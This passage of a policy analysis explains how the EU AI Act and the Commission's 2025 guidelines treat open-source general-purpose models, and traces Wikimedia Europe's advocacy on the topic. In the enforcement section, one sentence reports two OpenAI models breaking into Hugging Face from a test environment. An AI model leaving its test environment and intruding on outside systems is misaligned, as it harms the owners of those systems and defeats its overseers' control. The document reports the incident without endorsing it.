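The April letter, which "Wikimedia" signed, asked only for the removal of the sentence that kept general-purpose models out of the exemption. The adopted Act does not contain that sentence, but the exemption in Article 2(12) covers only AI systems. Open general-purpose models are therefore still subject to the Act, though they are relieved of some duties.

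In practice the signatories came closer to their aim than this suggests. The EU database in the final Act is for high-risk systems, so EleutherAI would not have to register the research models in the letter's main example. It also would not need a conformity assessment for them or the technical documentation required by Article 53. If the models count as general-purpose, which depends partly on guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, EleutherAI would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Since it trained all the models on the same data, one summary might cover them.

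Recital 109 goes further for people who develop models for non-professional purposes or scientific research. Under the recital, they should not have to comply with the general-purpose model duties, although it encourages them to do so voluntarily. This is very close to what the April letter requested for volunteers and universities. The exception's weakness is that it appears only in a recital, not in Article 53.

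The final Act meets much of what Wikimedia Europe's October statement asked for on training data. Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary of the training content, whether or not copyright protects it, but not a list of every work. The signatories also wanted lighter duties, but open models need the same kind of summary as closed ones. Recital 109 allows simpler ways of complying for small companies, but it offers little to a non-commercial project that is neither amateur nor scientific.

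### The dispute over open-washing

Open Future disliked the exemption for open models almost as soon as it saw it. *A Frankenstein-like approach*, by Paul Keller, was published on 14 December 2023 and drew on a leaked compromise text. Keller found the tiers very similar to the coalition's proposal and thought they left open-source developers enough room. But the negotiators had then added a separate exemption for open models on top of the tiers.

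The objection was that this exemption removed the wrong duties. Well-run open-source projects normally document their work, and a developer who has already published the weights and architecture should find this relatively easy. Without the duty, an open model could be less well documented than a proprietary one, and companies would have a reason to choose an open licence while ignoring its spirit. Critics use the term open-washing for presenting a model as open while sharing little of what would let others understand it. Keller wanted lawmakers to limit the open-source exemption to AI systems and regulate models through the tiers.

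The complaint that lawmakers had exempted too much was consistent with the July paper, but the comparison with proprietary models needs some care. A closed provider shows its technical documentation to authorities on request and gives other information to its business customers, but doesn't have to publish any of it. An open provider must publish its weights and some facts about the model, so outsiders may still learn more from the open model. The argument is stronger for evaluation results and training details, which a closed provider must record and an open one need not.

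Lawmakers kept the exemption but tightened the wording. The leaked text exempted open models from the whole Act except for listed duties. Article 53(2) instead lists the duties that open models are exempt from, so all others still apply, including the duty to cooperate with the authorities. The adopted article also spells out what the licence must allow, which makes it harder to claim the exemption with a licence that forbids modification. It does not require anyone to publish the training data. Concern about false labels continued, and in April 2025 the Open Source Initiative wrote to the Commission about their consequences for enforcement (*Mislabelling of Open Source AI*, 2025).

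Creative Commons had responded more favourably to the same leaked compromise. Its first reaction, *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version*, came out three days before Keller's article and described the exemption for models as "further breathing room for open source developers". But Creative Commons called the compute threshold arbitrary and only loosely related to a model's impact. It also noted that people still disagreed about what an open-source licence meant for AI, and hoped the protection would go to models whose openness really helped outsiders examine them.

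Creative Commons also worried that developers who put a model on a globally accessible website might have to follow the strictest copyright rules anywhere, because the draft expected models on the EU market to respect EU copyright rules even if they were trained elsewhere. An open licence does not remove this risk, since the Act still requires developers of open models to have a copyright policy.

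Some researchers think the Act still covers too much. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that lawmakers promised not to interfere with science but overlooked how AI researchers work. Researchers commonly publish code and models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper, and doing so may take them outside the research exclusions. The paper proposes amendments to give researchers more legal certainty. Orrick considers the exemption for models broader than the one for systems, but still limited.

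These complaints are compatible with Keller's because they concern different groups. A researcher may have trouble telling whether an upload falls under the Act, while a well-funded company that releases a model just below the systemic-risk threshold can skip documentation it easily has the money to produce. Article 53(2) applies the same rules to both once their models are on the market.

### Wikimedia Europe's reading

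Wikimedia Europe took little part in this dispute. In the report they sent just before the member states voted, Dimi and Michele described the "infamous AI Act's saga" and promised a more detailed analysis once it was over. They wrote much more about free software under the Cyber Resilience Act, complaining among other things that lawmakers had put definitions in recitals, "the non-active part of the text". The AI Act also puts its description of a component in a recital, but they did not mention this.

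The promised analysis came around the end of February 2024 and was a few paragraphs long. Dimi and Michele explained that the Act often regulates particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Their main conclusion for Wikimedia was that none of the AI systems used by or on its projects appeared to be high-risk. They described the documentation duties for general-purpose models but not the exemption from them for open-source models.

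They also described the training summary as covering copyrighted material, although Article 53(1)(d) covers all training content. They correctly added that copyrighted material in practice includes freely licensed content. This matters to Wikipedia, whose authors keep their copyright and license their work to everyone. On either reading, a model developer who trained on Wikipedia would have to account for it in the summary.

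The silence about open source is odd for an organisation whose movement had signed the April letter. The most likely explanation is that the Brussels team was checking the Act for direct effects on Wikimedia's own projects. The high-risk definitions did not cover a volunteer's bot, and the exemption for general-purpose models mainly helps the people who train them. Dimitrov's round-up of EU legislation for Dutch Wikimedians, written on 1 April 2024, did not mention the AI Act, which Parliament had adopted less than three weeks earlier.

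## How the exemption works under the Commission's guidelines and enforcement

The Act did not specify how much training makes a model general-purpose, or exactly which terms an open licence may contain. The European Commission addressed both questions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the duties for these models began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

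### Which models count

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

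The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its April 2025 consultation. It explains in a footnote that it raised the figure because several of its original reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission decided that such models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The coalition had made a similar point in 2023. However, the Commission responded only by raising the threshold, so the change doesn't help a non-profit that trains a model with more compute than that.

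The main example in the April 2023 letter was Pythia, EleutherAI's suite of 16 research models. The largest has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That works out at roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the proposed threshold but well below the final one. The Commission also treats the successive stages of a model's development as a single model, so the 154 saved versions of each model would not have multiplied the paperwork even if the models had been larger.

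The guidelines are less favourable to the coalition on uploading. The Commission lists a first upload to a public repository among its examples of placing a model on the market. It treats the uploader as the provider, which benefits GitHub and Hugging Face as hosts. If a collaborative group develops the model, the provider is usually the group's coordinator, which is hard to apply to volunteers who have never appointed one. The Commission repeats the Act's condition that the supply must be part of a commercial activity but does not explain when a free upload meets it.

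### Licences and money

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence from the exemption for models:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on passing on the model or its components;
- an additional licence for anyone with more than a certain number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

Developers may verify who is downloading a model, as a security measure, if they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

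The guidelines are inconsistent about safety terms in licences. One paragraph rules out every restriction on use beyond the terms on credit and redistribution that recital 102 allows. A later one lets developers forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. The later paragraph is more specific and probably the better guide to what the Commission will accept. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software would not allow such restrictions, because it bars licences from excluding any field of use.

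Developers lose the exemption if they monetise the model. Monetising includes charging commercial users while academics use the model for free, making people buy support to get access, and hosting the model only on a site that charges or shows advertisements. It also includes demanding personal data in return for access, unless the developer needs the data strictly for the model's security. A developer who used a download form to collect contacts for a marketing list would lose the exemption. Developers can still offer optional paid support and premium versions, and the Commission does not count transactions between microenterprises as monetisation.

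The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and the exemption excludes monetised models. The typical beneficiary is therefore a company that gives its model away and sells optional services around it.

Exempt developers must still publish information about the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what others need to build it into a system. The requirement addresses the complaint about open-washing to a small extent, but it doesn't cover the training process or the evaluation results.

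### Three models as examples

For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the Commission accepts the approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies it to three well-known models as if their developers were releasing them now. But all three came out before August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Status if newly released |
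|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.6 billion | 472 billion | about 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Below the general-purpose criterion |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | about 4 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 4 × 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose with systemic risk |

EleutherAI was still a volunteer group when it released GPT-NeoX-20B under the Apache 2.0 licence in 2022. It would probably have none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, whatever licence it had chosen. Ordinary copyright law would still apply.

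BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. If the release counted as commercial, BigScience would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It might also need technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model, because BLOOM's licence may not qualify for the exemption. The licence forbids certain uses, including law enforcement and medical advice. The ban on law enforcement plausibly protects fundamental rights, but the blanket ban on medical advice is harder to call proportionate because it also covers harmless uses.

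Meta would have to meet all the duties for Llama 3.1 405B, including those on systemic risk, whatever the model's licence. The licence would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate one.

Volunteer projects are protected mostly because they cannot afford much computation. On the Commission's assumptions about the speed and utilisation of an Nvidia H100 chip, reaching the threshold of 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $170,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Few volunteers have that much money, but a group with donated supercomputer time can easily pass the threshold, as BigScience did. Small models can pass it too. One of the Commission's reference models has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion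 tokens.

### Open-weight models near the systemic-risk threshold

Many of the strongest open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the calculation of training compute should count only the active ones. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in early 2026, has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. Z.ai reported training it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The same method gives about 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

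These estimates are low because, for the systemic-risk tier, the Commission also counts later training and the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data. GLM-5 would reach the threshold with less than 50% more compute, so a somewhat larger successor would probably exceed it.

When a developer uses distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, the Commission does not count the computation behind the "parent" model toward the systemic-risk threshold. A developer could therefore get fairly close to a systemic-risk model's abilities while staying below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it notices the model.

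### Changing someone else's model

Volunteers often adapt models released by others. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model.

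When the number of parameters stays the same, this amounts to comparing the number of tokens. Suppose a Wikipedia volunteer wants to fine-tune a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The volunteer would have to use more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, but all of English Wikipedia has only several billion. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and it may revise its approach as people use more compute for them. Anyone who becomes a provider this way has to document only the modification and the data used for it.

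### The copyright duties that remain

A developer who qualifies for the exemption still has to provide a copyright policy and a training summary, which are the main remaining work. One policy can cover all of the developer's models, but each model on the market needs a summary.

This is manageable for developers who collect their own data and keep records, but harder for those who train on datasets that other people assembled years ago, as open-source projects often do, because rightsholders' opt-outs may have changed or the records may be missing. For models released before August 2025, the Commission does not require providers to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" material where that is impossible, where information about the data is unavailable, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in the policy and the summary. The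 allowance does not cover new models trained on old datasets.

### The dispute over the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures. The Open Source Initiative applied to take part in drafting it and found terms in the first draft that would have made it impossible for open-source projects to comply. One of these terms required developers to have an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with a model. Under the Initiative's definition, an open-source licence cannot forbid particular uses, so developers would have had to choose between following the Code and using an open licence.

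The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made these policies optional, as the Open Source Initiative reported. The Initiative presents this as its own success, which may be fair, although many other groups were also commenting on the drafts.

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission expects providers who do not sign it to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. These providers may also receive more requests for information. An open-source developer who has to account only for the copyright policy and the summary has less to explain, but may have nobody assigned to respond.

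### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

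The maximum fine for a small non-profit is €15 million, which could bankrupt almost any of them. The Commission has promised a proportionate approach, so a fine of that size is very unlikely, but the possibility may still put off a cautious volunteer. Withdrawing a model from the market is also less effective for open models than for closed ones, because downloaded copies stay in circulation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he concludes that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, and to have prepared their documents.

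The Office will probably concentrate on the largest providers, if only because it has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It is also under pressure to prioritise the most powerful models. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, one of the coalition's members, from a test environment. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, the former co-rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

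The Office may learn of small developers through complaints instead. It has opened channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models. A company using an open model could complain about the developer's copyright policy, but not about missing documentation that the developer is exempt from providing.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The package did not change the exemption for general-purpose models or delay enforcement against their providers. It affects open source mostly through its rules on AI systems, including the two new bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

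The larger change is a delay. According to 高, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Openly licensed and proprietary high-risk systems get the same extra time. The delay presumably also postpones the difficulty over written agreements under Article 25(4).

Developers of open systems that generate text, images, audio or video had less time. Since August 2026, they have had to ensure that the output carries machine-readable marks, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market. An open licence does not exempt them from this duty, and anyone who can edit the code may be able to remove the marking.

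### Wikimedia Europe after the Act

Wikimedia Europe returned to open-source AI in November 2025, when it signed an open letter to President Macron, Chancellor Merz and Commission President von der Leyen before a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. The Wikimedia Europe newsletter confirms that the organisation signed, along with the German and French affiliates. According to Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI*, more than 40 organisations signed, including five of the six groups behind the July 2023 position paper.

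Mozilla coordinated the letter, which asks the leaders to make open source central to their plans for digital sovereignty. It calls for investment in every layer of open-source AI so that Europe depends less on foreign suppliers. The first of its five proposals concerns the public sector. The letter argues that Europe cannot buy sovereignty "off a shelf" and has to build it (Open Source Initiative, *Open letter*, 2025).

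The letter, about public support for open-source AI, was closer to Wikimedia's original interest than the exemption had been. In 2021 the Brussels team had wanted the public sector to use open-source AI. But the team was not impressed by the summit, and wrote in the newsletter that they "struggle to point to concrete and palpable outputs".

When the Commission proposed its two omnibus packages that same month, Wikimedia Europe concentrated on the general one, which covers data and privacy, rather than the one on AI. Its February newsletter reported that its formal feedback dealt with changes to the EU's data protection law and the rules on reusing government data (Wikimedia Europe, 2026). Wikimedia Europe objected that the Commission had proposed redefining personal data without first doing a proper assessment, but welcomed a plan to let people set their cookie preferences once in the browser.

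The newsletter referred readers to the association's blog post on the omnibus and the Russmedia decision for a fuller explanation. In that case, on 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice held an online marketplace responsible for personal data in its users' advertisements. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU rules on online marketplaces liability for user content under the GDPR* (2025) explains that the operator could not avoid this responsibility by relying on the legal protection for hosting services, and that the ruling brings strict duties to check content before publication. Although the case was about advertisements, Wikimedia has reason to worry, because Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and nobody could check all of them for personal data first.

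The dispute over government data has more to do with AI models. The Commission wanted public bodies to be able to set special conditions and higher charges for very large companies. Wikimedia Europe, together with Creative Commons and COMMUNIA, warned that this would be incompatible with standard free licences. In their one-page brief, COMMUNIA (2026) argued that public bodies would probably replace open licences with conditional ones, making the data difficult or impossible to combine with other sources in open projects. Public bodies could instead charge large companies for a faster or more convenient service, such as automated access, without changing the licence.

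The Commission was proposing special terms for very large companies in licences for public data, although it rejects a similar condition in open-source model licences. Meta's condition for companies with more than 700 million users, for example, disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption. The campaign continued in July with COMMUNIA's *Open letter* (2026), which defended standard open licences. Its signatories included Wikimedia Europe and the Wikimedia affiliates in Germany, Spain, France and Italy.
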